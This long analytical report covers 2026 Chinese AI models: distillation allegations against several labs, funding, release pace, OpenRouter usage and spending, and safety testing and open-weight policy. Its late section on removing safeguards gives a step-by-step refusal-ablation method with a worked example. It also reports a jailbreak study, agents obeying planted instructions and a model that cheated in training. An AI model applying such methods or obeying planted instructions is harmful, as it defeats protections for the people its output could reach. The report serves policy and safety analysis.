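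On 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

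The table lists what each company sought, according to Anthropic's February accusations as reported by The Decoder. The last column gives the score of each firm's next major model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index.

| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Reported aims | Next model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning steps, grades for reinforcement learning, censored answers on political topics | 44 (V4 Pro preview) |
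| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, programming, vision, Claude's reasoning | 57 (Kimi K3) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by agents | 44 (M3) |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | – | 56 (Qwen3.8-Max) |

According to Peng, Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted campaigns in which three Chinese labs sent millions of user queries through Claude to collect training data. Such queries would be especially useful because they show what real customers ask for.

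On 8 September, the American government also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: the four in the table, plus Zhipu and StepFun, another Chinese start-up. The agencies said that the companies had done this "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also listed which American systems each company had used and for what purpose, such as mathematics or checking code. *США стверджують, що Alibaba та DeepSeek «систематично» викрадали моделі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, summarises the accusations.

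China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

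Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusation in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's own conduct also weakens its position, because in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

Anthropic's totals are probably about right, because it can count the exchanges on its own service. Linking thousands of accounts to a particular company takes more inference, and outsiders haven't seen the records Anthropic used. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which looks more like a coordinated project than thousands of separate customers. But Anthropic can't see how the answers were used, and some of the traffic may have come from staff comparing models or using Claude to write code.

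### How much distillation could explain

Distillation could not have replaced pre-training. At an assumed average of 2,000 tokens each, the 28.8 million exchanges with Alibaba's alleged accounts would total about 58 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 on about 33 trillion, more than 500 times as many.

It could matter a great deal in post-training, which uses much less data. The skills that Anthropic listed, above all programming and agent work, are also where the summer's models improved most. Alibaba's alleged campaign ended six weeks before the preview of Qwen3.8-Max, early enough for the company to have used the answers.

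But more alleged distillation did not mean higher scores. MiniMax allegedly had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, yet M3 scored 13 points lower than K3. M3 also scored no higher than the V4 Pro preview, although DeepSeek's alleged total was about a ninetieth of MiniMax's. The comparison is rough, because the models differ greatly in size and the firms may have distilled other American models too. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts.

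Washington's list also leaves out Meituan, Tencent and ByteDance. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, slightly above the 59.0 scored by M3 from MiniMax, which is on the list. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates video, which Claude doesn't do.

Neaher, a policy researcher, told DW that distillation was like a school that teaches pupils to pass tests without really understanding the subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro's uneven coding results fit this description, but heavy training on similar tasks would produce the same pattern.

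Distillation most likely shortened post-training for some of the firms, perhaps by weeks or a few months. It doesn't explain the efficient designs, the new base models or the progress of the firms that nobody has accused of it.

### Money and timing

The start-ups also had a lot of money to spend. In July Zhipu offered up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each to raise its HK$31.4 billion. By 30 June it had already spent nearly 94 per cent of the HK$4.9 billion from its stock market listing in January. Its research cost 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, more than four times its revenue. The new money would last about three years at the rate Zhipu spent in early 2026, but the company plans to spend faster.

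MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion in the same week, HK$9.5 billion from shares and HK$6.5 billion from bonds that investors can later exchange for shares. It planned to spend 80 per cent of the money on computing infrastructure and model development. MiniMax was worth about HK$93 billion, so the deal equalled 17 per cent of its value. Zhipu raised twice as much by giving up 4.2 per cent of its shares. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, promised to take no salary until the company achieves artificial general intelligence.

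DeepSeek had funded itself until June, when it completed its first round of outside funding for more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), though over 20 billion yuan of that came from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. By October it was raising at least $12 billion more with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). CNBC's sources put the new round at up to $15 billion, and Chinese outlets reported about 100 billion yuan, which is nearly the same amount.

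Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan fund their competitors' models as well as their own. All three have invested in Moonshot, and Alibaba owns part of MiniMax, 全天候科技 noted. Tencent also has a stake in DeepSeek.

Most of this money arrived too late to explain the summer's quick releases. MiniMax had released M3 and Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 before either company sold its new shares, and GLM-5.3 followed only five weeks after Zhipu's sale. The fundraising probably matters more for later models such as M4. The fundraising did give the companies a reason to release quickly, because a rival's better model could rapidly lower their share prices, as K3 did.

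钛媒体 reported that Chinese companies also timed announcements around the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai in July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and had a stand for it at the conference the next day. On 19 July, Alibaba announced the Qwen3.8 preview and DeepSeek began offering the official V4 to some users. But K3 is the only one of the ten listed releases from that week, so the conference explains the cluster of announcements in mid-July but little about the timing of the other nine releases.

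### Did the restrictions help China?

CNBC reported in August that American restrictions had sped up Chinese innovation. According to IT之家's summary, CNBC's source, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, said the restrictions had limited China's most advanced chips but had also accelerated local innovation and gains in efficiency.

A company that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one, and the summer's models use many methods for doing so. But American companies made similar savings without such restrictions. OpenAI, for example, cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 per cent, because cheaper tokens are useful however many chips a company owns. Chinese firms would very likely have developed many of the same methods anyway, and with more chips they could also have trained larger models and tested more ideas.

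The restrictions still clearly limited how well the firms could serve customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after releasing K3, and DeepSeek began charging double at busy times. Training a model takes chips for a limited time, but serving it takes more chips with every new customer. Professor Fedasiuk told The Washington Post that if Chinese models kept improving, the two countries would compete mainly over deploying the best AI, no longer over building it. The shortage of chips would then matter more.

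In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". American models have gained ground since then, which suggests that the controls may be having a delayed effect, but the newest models from both countries are too recent to be sure.

### The pace after August

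Chinese developers released 16 models in September, according to *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026). The number comes from Nikkei Asia, which counted only leading companies. That would be about four times the pace of ten models in 74 days.

It almost certainly hadn't, because the two counts seem to include different kinds of models. Peng's digest for 6 to 12 September mentions four new Chinese models: DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a speech model from Tencent, an image-reading model from Ant Group and an experimental agent model from two smaller companies. Four a week is about 17 a month, so Nikkei's figure is plausible if it includes small and specialised models, most of which IT之家's summer list left out.

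The time each firm took to update its main language model is a better measure. The table counts previews as releases and dates GLM-5.2 from 13 June, when subscribers got access. IT之家's list gives 12 June, which would make Zhipu's interval 63 days and leave the average unchanged.

| Firm | Summer model | Next version | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, 13 August | V4.1 Flash, 10 September | 28 |
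| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, 3 August | September update, 2 September | 30 |
| Tencent | Hy3, 6 July | Hy4 preview, 28 August | 53 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2, 13 June | GLM-5.3, 14 August | 62 |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0, 30 June | LongCat-2.5 preview, 25 September | 87 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | 99 |
| MiniMax | M3, 1 June | M3.1 Flash, 19 October | 140 |

The average is 71 days, well above Nikkei's 44. Nikkei surveyed only four Chinese firms and may have counted more of their minor updates.

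The pace seems to have slowed a little in the autumn. Between 1 September and 3 December, these seven firms released at least nine models or official updates, including K3.1 Pro, LongCat-2.5, Hy4, Qwen4-Max and M4. That is about one every ten days, compared with one every seven or eight in the summer. The slowdown is uncertain because the difference would disappear if this count missed a few releases. EconoTimes expects delays to Zhipu's and Moonshot's next models. Those delays would be a much clearer sign that the chip shortage had begun to limit how often Chinese firms can release flagship models.

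## Who uses the Chinese models and who pays for them

In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese, but customers still spent more on American models for most kinds of work. Start-ups, individual programmers and some large companies use the Chinese models, mainly for high-volume tasks where a low price matters more than the best possible result. The Chinese models' share of spending has grown since the spring, from a very low level.

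### What OpenRouter counts

A developer who buys credit on OpenRouter can use more than 500 models through one account. By September, OpenRouter had over 10 million users and was handling more than 300 trillion tokens a month. The marketplace suits people who compare models and switch often, so its customers probably care more about price than most. A bank that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company.

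Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the rankings leave out usage through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models on customers' own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of their sales through the first three of these channels. The rankings also leave out some usage of Chinese models, such as through DeepSeek's own app.

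The weekly comparisons in the press also cover only the nine most used models. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones handled 19 trillion, a ratio of almost six to one. But OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in total that week, so the comparison left out 38 per cent of them. The Chinese share of all tokens could be anywhere from 53 to 91 per cent.

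The Chinese models' lead is smaller when more models are counted. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* ("Weekly token ranking") covered the top 20 models in the week to 9 August. Ten were Chinese and ten American, and the Chinese models handled 2.4 times as many tokens as the American ones.

The Chinese models' lead almost disappears when measured in requests instead of tokens. In the week from 19 October, the five largest Chinese developers on OpenRouter received 45.7 per cent of requests, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 44.1 per cent. At about the same time, the Chinese models in the top ten handled more than four times as many tokens as the American ones. This is probably because the American models get more short requests, such as sorting a message, while the Chinese ones get more long agent tasks, which take far more input.

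Some of the tokens are also free. Sinolytics, a China-focused consultancy, attributes a jump of about 150 per cent in weekly volume to free offers of Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In late October, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth on OpenRouter with 12.6 trillion tokens a week. By early December it had left the top ten, and the paid version handled 4.6 trillion.

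### Leading in tokens and trailing in revenue

OpenRouter also publishes spending by type of task. Liu reported in The Business Times in August that Chinese models had the largest share in only seven of these nearly 30 categories. American models led most of the others.

Both rankings can be right. Suppose customers send 90 agent tasks to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices and 10 to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and each task uses as many tokens as the agent task in the earlier price comparisons.

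| | V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90 | 10 |
| Share of tokens | 90% | 10% |
| Cost per task | 2.4¢ | $1.76 |
| Total spending | $2.16 | $17.60 |
| Share of spending | 11% | 89% |

DeepSeek would have to handle about 73 tasks to earn as much as OpenAI earns from one.

Data from Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, shows the same pattern. Its AI Gateway resembles OpenRouter, but most of the traffic comes from products that businesses already run. The table combines Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Vercel's July results, and the August figures from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The last column divides the share of spending by the share of tokens.

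| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price per token, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | – |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About a seventh |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% | About a quarter |
| August | 56% | 14% | About a quarter |

These figures approximate those for Chinese models. In the June data, Vercel counted only four open-weight developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. It valued all tokens at list price, so the spending shares don't reflect any private discounts.

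These models' share of spending more than doubled between June and July, while their share of tokens rose by only a quarter. Customers probably began paying for more expensive Chinese models, since July was GLM-5.2's first full month and Kimi K3 came out in the middle of it. DeepSeek still had by far the most volume among the Chinese firms. Vercel reported that DeepSeek had under 1 per cent of the gateway's tokens in April and ranked second in July, behind Anthropic.

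Anthropic received 61 per cent of spending in June with 32 per cent of the tokens. Its share was at least 72 per cent for programming agents, back-office agents and tools that generate apps, all work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

The pattern was reversed in video. ByteDance's Seedance models accounted for 49 per cent of Vercel customers' spending on video in June but only 34 per cent of the clips. The American company xAI accounted for 42 per cent of the clips and 19 per cent of the spending. Chinese developers can evidently charge a premium where customers think their models are the best.

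DeepSeek earns little money for the large number of tokens its models handle. Its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was 475 million yuan (about $71 million), or about $10 million a month, according to figures from The Information cited in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Moonshot's recurring revenue had reached a rate of $25 million a month by June, although its models handled far fewer tokens on OpenRouter.

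DeepSeek's low prices covered the cost of running its models. Its API business spent 17 cents of every dollar customers paid on serving them, a gross margin of 83 per cent. The company as a whole still lost 715 million yuan, one and a half times its revenue.

### American companies that switched

American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported in July that the share had been over 30 per cent every week since 8 February 2026. The share reached a record 58 per cent in mid-July, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026).

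Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to American businesses, found a much smaller shift. Its AI Index tracks what its customers pay for tokens and subscriptions. In July, 6.1 per cent of the customers that bought any AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5 per cent and OpenAI's was 39.7 per cent, and both were still rising.

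The two results are compatible. OpenRouter's 58 per cent is a share of tokens among companies that already use a marketplace, and a few heavy users can raise it a lot. Ramp counts companies, including the many that only buy a few subscriptions to Claude or ChatGPT. Its 6.1 per cent includes some companies that use American open models, but leaves out any that download a Chinese model and run it themselves. Vercel's figure is between the two. About one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, and some of those models were American, such as Google's Gemma.

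Several companies have described what they changed:

- Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said that Anthropic's bills had exceeded the payroll for more than two dozen employees. V4 was "10x cheaper" and saved the company millions of dollars.
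- The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs, Fortune (2026) reported.
- Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, built its Thomson-1 model on an adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen. The model took over document-review tasks that had run on Claude.
- Harvey, a legal technology company backed by OpenAI, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Harvey says Tenet beats K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

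Lindy and Coinbase wanted lower bills. Thomson Reuters and Harvey also needed weights they could retrain for a specialised job. American open models can be retrained too, but Nolan cites a Hugging Face finding that the most capable open model in almost every month of 2026 was Chinese.

One person interviewed by NPR in July doubted that the shift would last, expecting American developers to respond competitively. Another, Gordner of the start-up Comment.io, thought those developers might have to charge more as they prepared to go public. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna two weeks later, in line with the first prediction. By the week to 9 August, Luna was the fifth most used model on OpenRouter, ending several weeks in which the top five were all Chinese. The Chinese models' token volume nevertheless kept growing.

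### What European and Asian buyers want

European companies put security, compliance and performance ahead of cost when they choose AI, according to a study Fong cites from the research firm IDC. Kitty Fok, who runs IDC's China business, said that performance standards and local regulations come first and that a competitive price is an extra benefit. Fong doesn't say how many companies IDC asked or what the questions were, so it is hard to tell how reliable the finding is.

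Fong takes the study as evidence that Chinese AI doesn't win on price alone. But the finding is about what European buyers want, and doesn't show that Chinese models meet those requirements. Price could also decide a purchase even when a company truthfully ranks it last, because the company may reject every model that fails its security rules and then choose the cheapest of the rest.

An analyst quoted by Sinolytics similarly said that in general, "if the model is good enough, more for less wins", but that in Europe the outcome would depend on whether Chinese providers could solve other problems first. Some large European companies are already customers. The German engineering company Siemens is adopting Chinese AI tools, ThePrint reported, citing the Financial Times.

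Apple uses AI services from Alibaba and Baidu for Apple Intelligence in China. Fong attributes this to their skill with the language and their compliance with Chinese rules. Apple's case differs from Lindy's because Apple can't simply offer Chinese customers the American services it uses elsewhere.

American buyers also face a political risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this. If sanctions followed, a company that builds a product around a Chinese service might have to replace that service quickly.

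### Whose server receives the data

Many of these worries depend on where the model runs. A company can use an open model such as GLM-5.2 in three ways:

| Where the model runs | Who receives the company's data | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's own service | Zhipu | Zhipu |
| A hosting company's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| The company's own servers | Nobody outside | Suppliers of chips and electricity |

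With the first option, customers' documents and code go to a Chinese company, which may be unacceptable to a bank or hospital. With the second, they go to a provider that the customer can choose for its location and contract. The same model may be available from both a Chinese and an American host, and OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to providers they trust.

Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, chose the third option and runs GLM-5.2 on a local server for some of the tasks he used to give Claude Code. He told Liu that it was as good as Claude for about 70 per cent of his daily work. None of his data reaches Zhipu. *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (Mathur, 2026) makes the same point about open models in general. The weights could still have security flaws, wherever the model runs.

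The options that protect data best bring the developer the least money. Li pays Zhipu nothing, because the MIT licence doesn't require payment, and his usage doesn't appear in any ranking. Thomson Reuters may not pay Alibaba anything for Qwen either. Nolan reported that Moonshot hopes to avoid this with K3 and has asked American cloud companies for up to 30 per cent of what they earn from hosting it.

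### Claude users in China

Some people in China also use American models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but a video creator in Chengdu, whom Liu calls Cheng Xiao, considers it "smarter" than the alternatives for complex programming. Cheng hides his location with a virtual private network and pays an intermediary to add money to his account. When Anthropic blocked his latest account, he switched to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

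Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill its models, but ordinary customers in China, like Cheng, also have to disguise their location. A false location alone is therefore weak evidence that an account belongs to a rival developer.

Sinolytics notes that China has issued warnings too, with its industry ministry alleging that Claude Code contained a "backdoor", a hidden way into a user's system. The allegation could discourage companies more than individuals, who have less to lose and can switch tools easily.

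### Are Chinese firms winning more headlines and searches?

Fong wrote that Chinese companies were "increasingly capturing international headlines and search traffic" but gave no figures for either. The claim about headlines is plausible, since Bloomberg and newspapers in Seoul and Hong Kong counted the summer's releases and K3 was major news in the United States. But this does not show that Chinese companies' share of coverage grew, because American developers were releasing models and making news just as often.

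Some of the headlines also come from Chinese state media, which regularly report the OpenRouter rankings. China Daily celebrated the Chinese models' 22nd straight week ahead of American ones, the Global Times their 24th, and China.org.cn their 30th.

The claim about search traffic remains untested. Usage doesn't measure search interest, because an app can send trillions of tokens to V4 Flash without its users learning the model's name. A fair test would compare searches for the companies' names over at least two years. DeepSeek drew a surge of worldwide attention in January 2025, so a comparison starting then might show flat or even lower interest in Chinese AI. The test would also have to exclude searches for people named Claude or Kimi, and Google's search data would miss most users in China.

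### Usage from September to December

The Chinese models' weekly lead on OpenRouter grew through the autumn. The table is in trillions of tokens and uses figures from China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Yicai Global, 2026) and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. All four rows appear to cover only the nine most used models.

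| Week ending | Chinese models | American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September | 62.2 | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| 11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| 22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| 7 December | 121.6 | 21.8 | 5.6 |

The September figure leaves out Space Bunny Alpha, an anonymous model that handled nearly 14 trillion tokens in less than a week. Some testers suspected MiniMax had made it. If they were right, the ratio that week was 5.4.

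Chinese models have led every week since the week of 27 April, just after DeepSeek released its V4 previews, and DeepSeek now accounts for most of the lead. Two versions of its V4.1 Flash handled 90.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December. The other four Chinese models in the top nine handled 30.8 trillion, only 1.4 times as many as the three American ones. A year earlier, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, and OpenRouter's total weekly volume was about a thirtieth of its November 2026 level.

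Between early January and mid-November, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). On 30 November, Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's for the first time that year, so the lead passed from one American developer to another.

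Writing software took 16.2 per cent of all spending on OpenRouter in November, more than any other type of task. American models still received most of that money. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share, at 22 per cent, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent, according to the German-language article *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) ("China's large language models extend their lead in API use").

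K3.1 Pro's share of spending on this work was a little under half of Opus 5.5's, and in the 30 days to 7 December it handled a little over half as many tokens across all tasks as Opus 5.5 did. This rough comparison suggests that K3.1 Pro earns nearly as much per token as a leading American model. Most of the gap between the Chinese models' token volume and their revenue comes from cheaper models such as V4.1 Flash.

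## Safety testing and the dispute over open weights

Chinese developers published much more about the summer models' capabilities than about their safety. The most useful outside evidence concerns hacking, where Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in July, but a later DeepSeek model came second in an October ranking. Critics of open weights argue that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The US government has so far restricted Chinese models mainly within the federal government, and the Chinese government has let companies keep publishing weights.

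### What the ten releases came with

A safety result can describe a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, or a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses to help a criminal. Four of the ten releases came with information at least related to safety.

| Model | What the developer reported |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | It cheated more often in training than GLM-5.1, so Zhipu added a filter |
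| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 on the hacking test ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 |
| Hy3 | Made-up content in 5.4 per cent of answers in internal tests |
| Kimi K3 | It may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf |

Only Zhipu's figure for GLM-5.3 measures a dangerous ability, and Zhipu responded to it by holding back the weights for 11 days of further checks. Tencent's figure for Hy3 measures reliability.

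Moonshot AI's warning about K3 includes no figures. The company listed 35 benchmark results in its launch announcement, none on safety. It advises developers who need K3 to stay within limits to write those limits into the model's instructions, which leaves much of the work to customers.

For the other five language models, MiniMax, Meituan, DeepSeek and Alibaba mainly promoted results about ability. The obvious risk with Seedance 2.5 is fake footage of real people. ByteDance earlier blocked uploads of real faces, but that doesn't show how often people get round the block.

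### Nine models out of 857

This pattern is common in China. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The table's two middle rows come from subtracting among the other totals.

| Safety information | Models | Share |
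|---|---|---|
| Result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result that matched a specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine developers include all of the summer's eight firms except Meituan, plus Baidu and StepFun.

The count treats every release equally, so a company that tested its best model thoroughly and released ten small variants without results would score one in eleven. The period also starts in 2021, before most developers anywhere published such tests. The share is therefore probably higher for recent flagship models, though still low, judging by the summer's releases.

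SemiAnalysis also couldn't count private tests, some of which Chinese law requires. Under rules from 2023, developers must pass a safety review before they offer a model to consumers, according to the slide deck *LLM History Series*. In the tests described by a 2024 technical standard, the developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer.

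Developers file these results with regulators and rarely publish them. The tests mostly cover what a model writes, so a model could pass and still be good at hacking. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in China. A company in Europe that downloads GLM-5.2 gets the weights without the filters on Zhipu's own service.

In July, Chinese authorities began building a broader safety benchmark for AI models, covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

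### How well the models can hack

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing centres, published the results of their joint test of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Its benchmarks included ExploitBench, the hacking test Zhipu also used for GLM-5.3.

K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On the Intelligence Index, K3 was only a few points behind. Moonshot had trained K3 heavily on programming, but finding a way to attack software evidently takes other skills too.

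The gap may have narrowed quickly. Three weeks later, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench. If the test conditions were similar, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of K3.

박 reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index in October, with 57 per cent, and was the best open-weight model there. This was the version of 17 October, so the result doesn't apply to V4 Flash or V4 Pro. Second place may exaggerate its ability compared with the best American models, because safeguards like Claude Fable 5's can lower a model's score on a hacking test.

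### Refusals and political censorship

A hacking score doesn't measure whether a model would refuse to help an attacker. CAISI tested this in September 2025 on DeepSeek's older R1-0528 model. It combined openly malicious requests with a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get round a model's safety training. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted in their tasks.

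DeepSeek has trained new base models since then, so V4 could be much better or no better. But the size of the gap makes the lack of published refusal tests for the summer's models more worrying.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Chinese developers must control political content, but their training data includes text critical of the party, and nobody can predict everything a model will write. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an older analysis, found that censorship limited what leading Chinese models could say without ruining their answers to other open-ended questions, so a heavily censored model can still score well on benchmarks.

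Some censorship happens in filters around a developer's service, and some is trained into the model itself. People who run the weights on their own servers avoid only the filters. Anthropic has alleged that DeepSeek used Claude to write censored answers on political topics, which, if true, is an example of censorship through training. Further training can undo this kind of censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and published the result.

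### How users can remove safeguards

The same access lets people remove a model's refusals. They can train it on examples of compliance with harmful requests, or use a cheaper method that needs hardly any training:

1. Run the model on harmful requests that it refuses and on harmless ones that it answers.
2. In one layer, average the lists of numbers that the model computes for each group. Subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result r.
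3. Whenever the model computes a list h, replace it with h − (h · r) r, which removes the part of h that points in the direction of r.

With lists of only two numbers, if r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then h · r = 3 and the new list is (0, 4). The second number, which has nothing to do with refusing, stays the same. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this method on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models then rarely refused harmful requests and lost little ability. The summer's largest models are many times that size, so the method might need some adapting.

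Customers of a closed model can't do this, because they never see h. The model's maker can also fix a weakness for everyone at once or close a suspicious account. Developers lose this control when they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Zhipu corrected GLM-5.3, the copies from 25 August would still work. According to 钛媒体, Anthropic and other companies argue that the risk grows as models become more capable and that open weights need stricter rules.

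### The case for publishing weights

Supporters reply that open weights let many more companies and researchers use and improve AI. Outsiders can also examine the exact model people use. DeepSeek withdrew V4 Pro from its own service after 32 days, but anyone can still test it. Arditi and colleagues needed open models to discover how refusals work, and that knowledge could help developers build safeguards that are harder to remove. Open models also let hosts compete, and the cheapest models put pressure on American prices.

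Much of the disagreement is about how much an open model adds to what attackers already have. American models were more than twice as good at hacking as K3 in the July results, which seems reassuring, but they run on servers where their makers can refuse requests and watch for abuse. An attacker may get more use from a weaker model that nobody monitors. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own software, but they then have to repair every serious one, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

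A model's size also affects how easily its use can be monitored. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, so most criminals would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B runs on a consumer machine, where no one else can see how it is used. Rules that treated all open weights alike would not account for this difference. It seems reasonable to publish most models and to test the strongest ones for hacking ability first, with enough time to act on the results. The four days in K3's case left very little time for that.

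Both sides have money at stake. Closed weights protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's income from API use and subscriptions. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, although 钛媒体 cautions that more efficient models may need fewer chips per task. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. Chinese developers use open weights to win over programmers and later sell cloud services and other products.

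### What Washington has done

American companies and individuals can still use Chinese models. The table shows the main measures on government use, with the two legislative proposals as they stood in mid-October.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | In force, dated 24 July | DeepSeek products in civilian federal agencies |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill introduced in the House on 1 October | AI models from "foreign entities of concern" across the federal government |
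| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposal | Models linked to ten Chinese companies, at the Department of Defense |

The Department of Homeland Security published its order on 20 October, almost three months after the date on it. The order requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, though agencies can ask for exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It is based on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains and doesn't apply to national security systems. It also doesn't cover private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

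The order also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That appears to include a copy of V4 Pro that runs on an American server and sends no data to China. This rule will be hard to enforce, because an agency may not know which model its supplier adapted.

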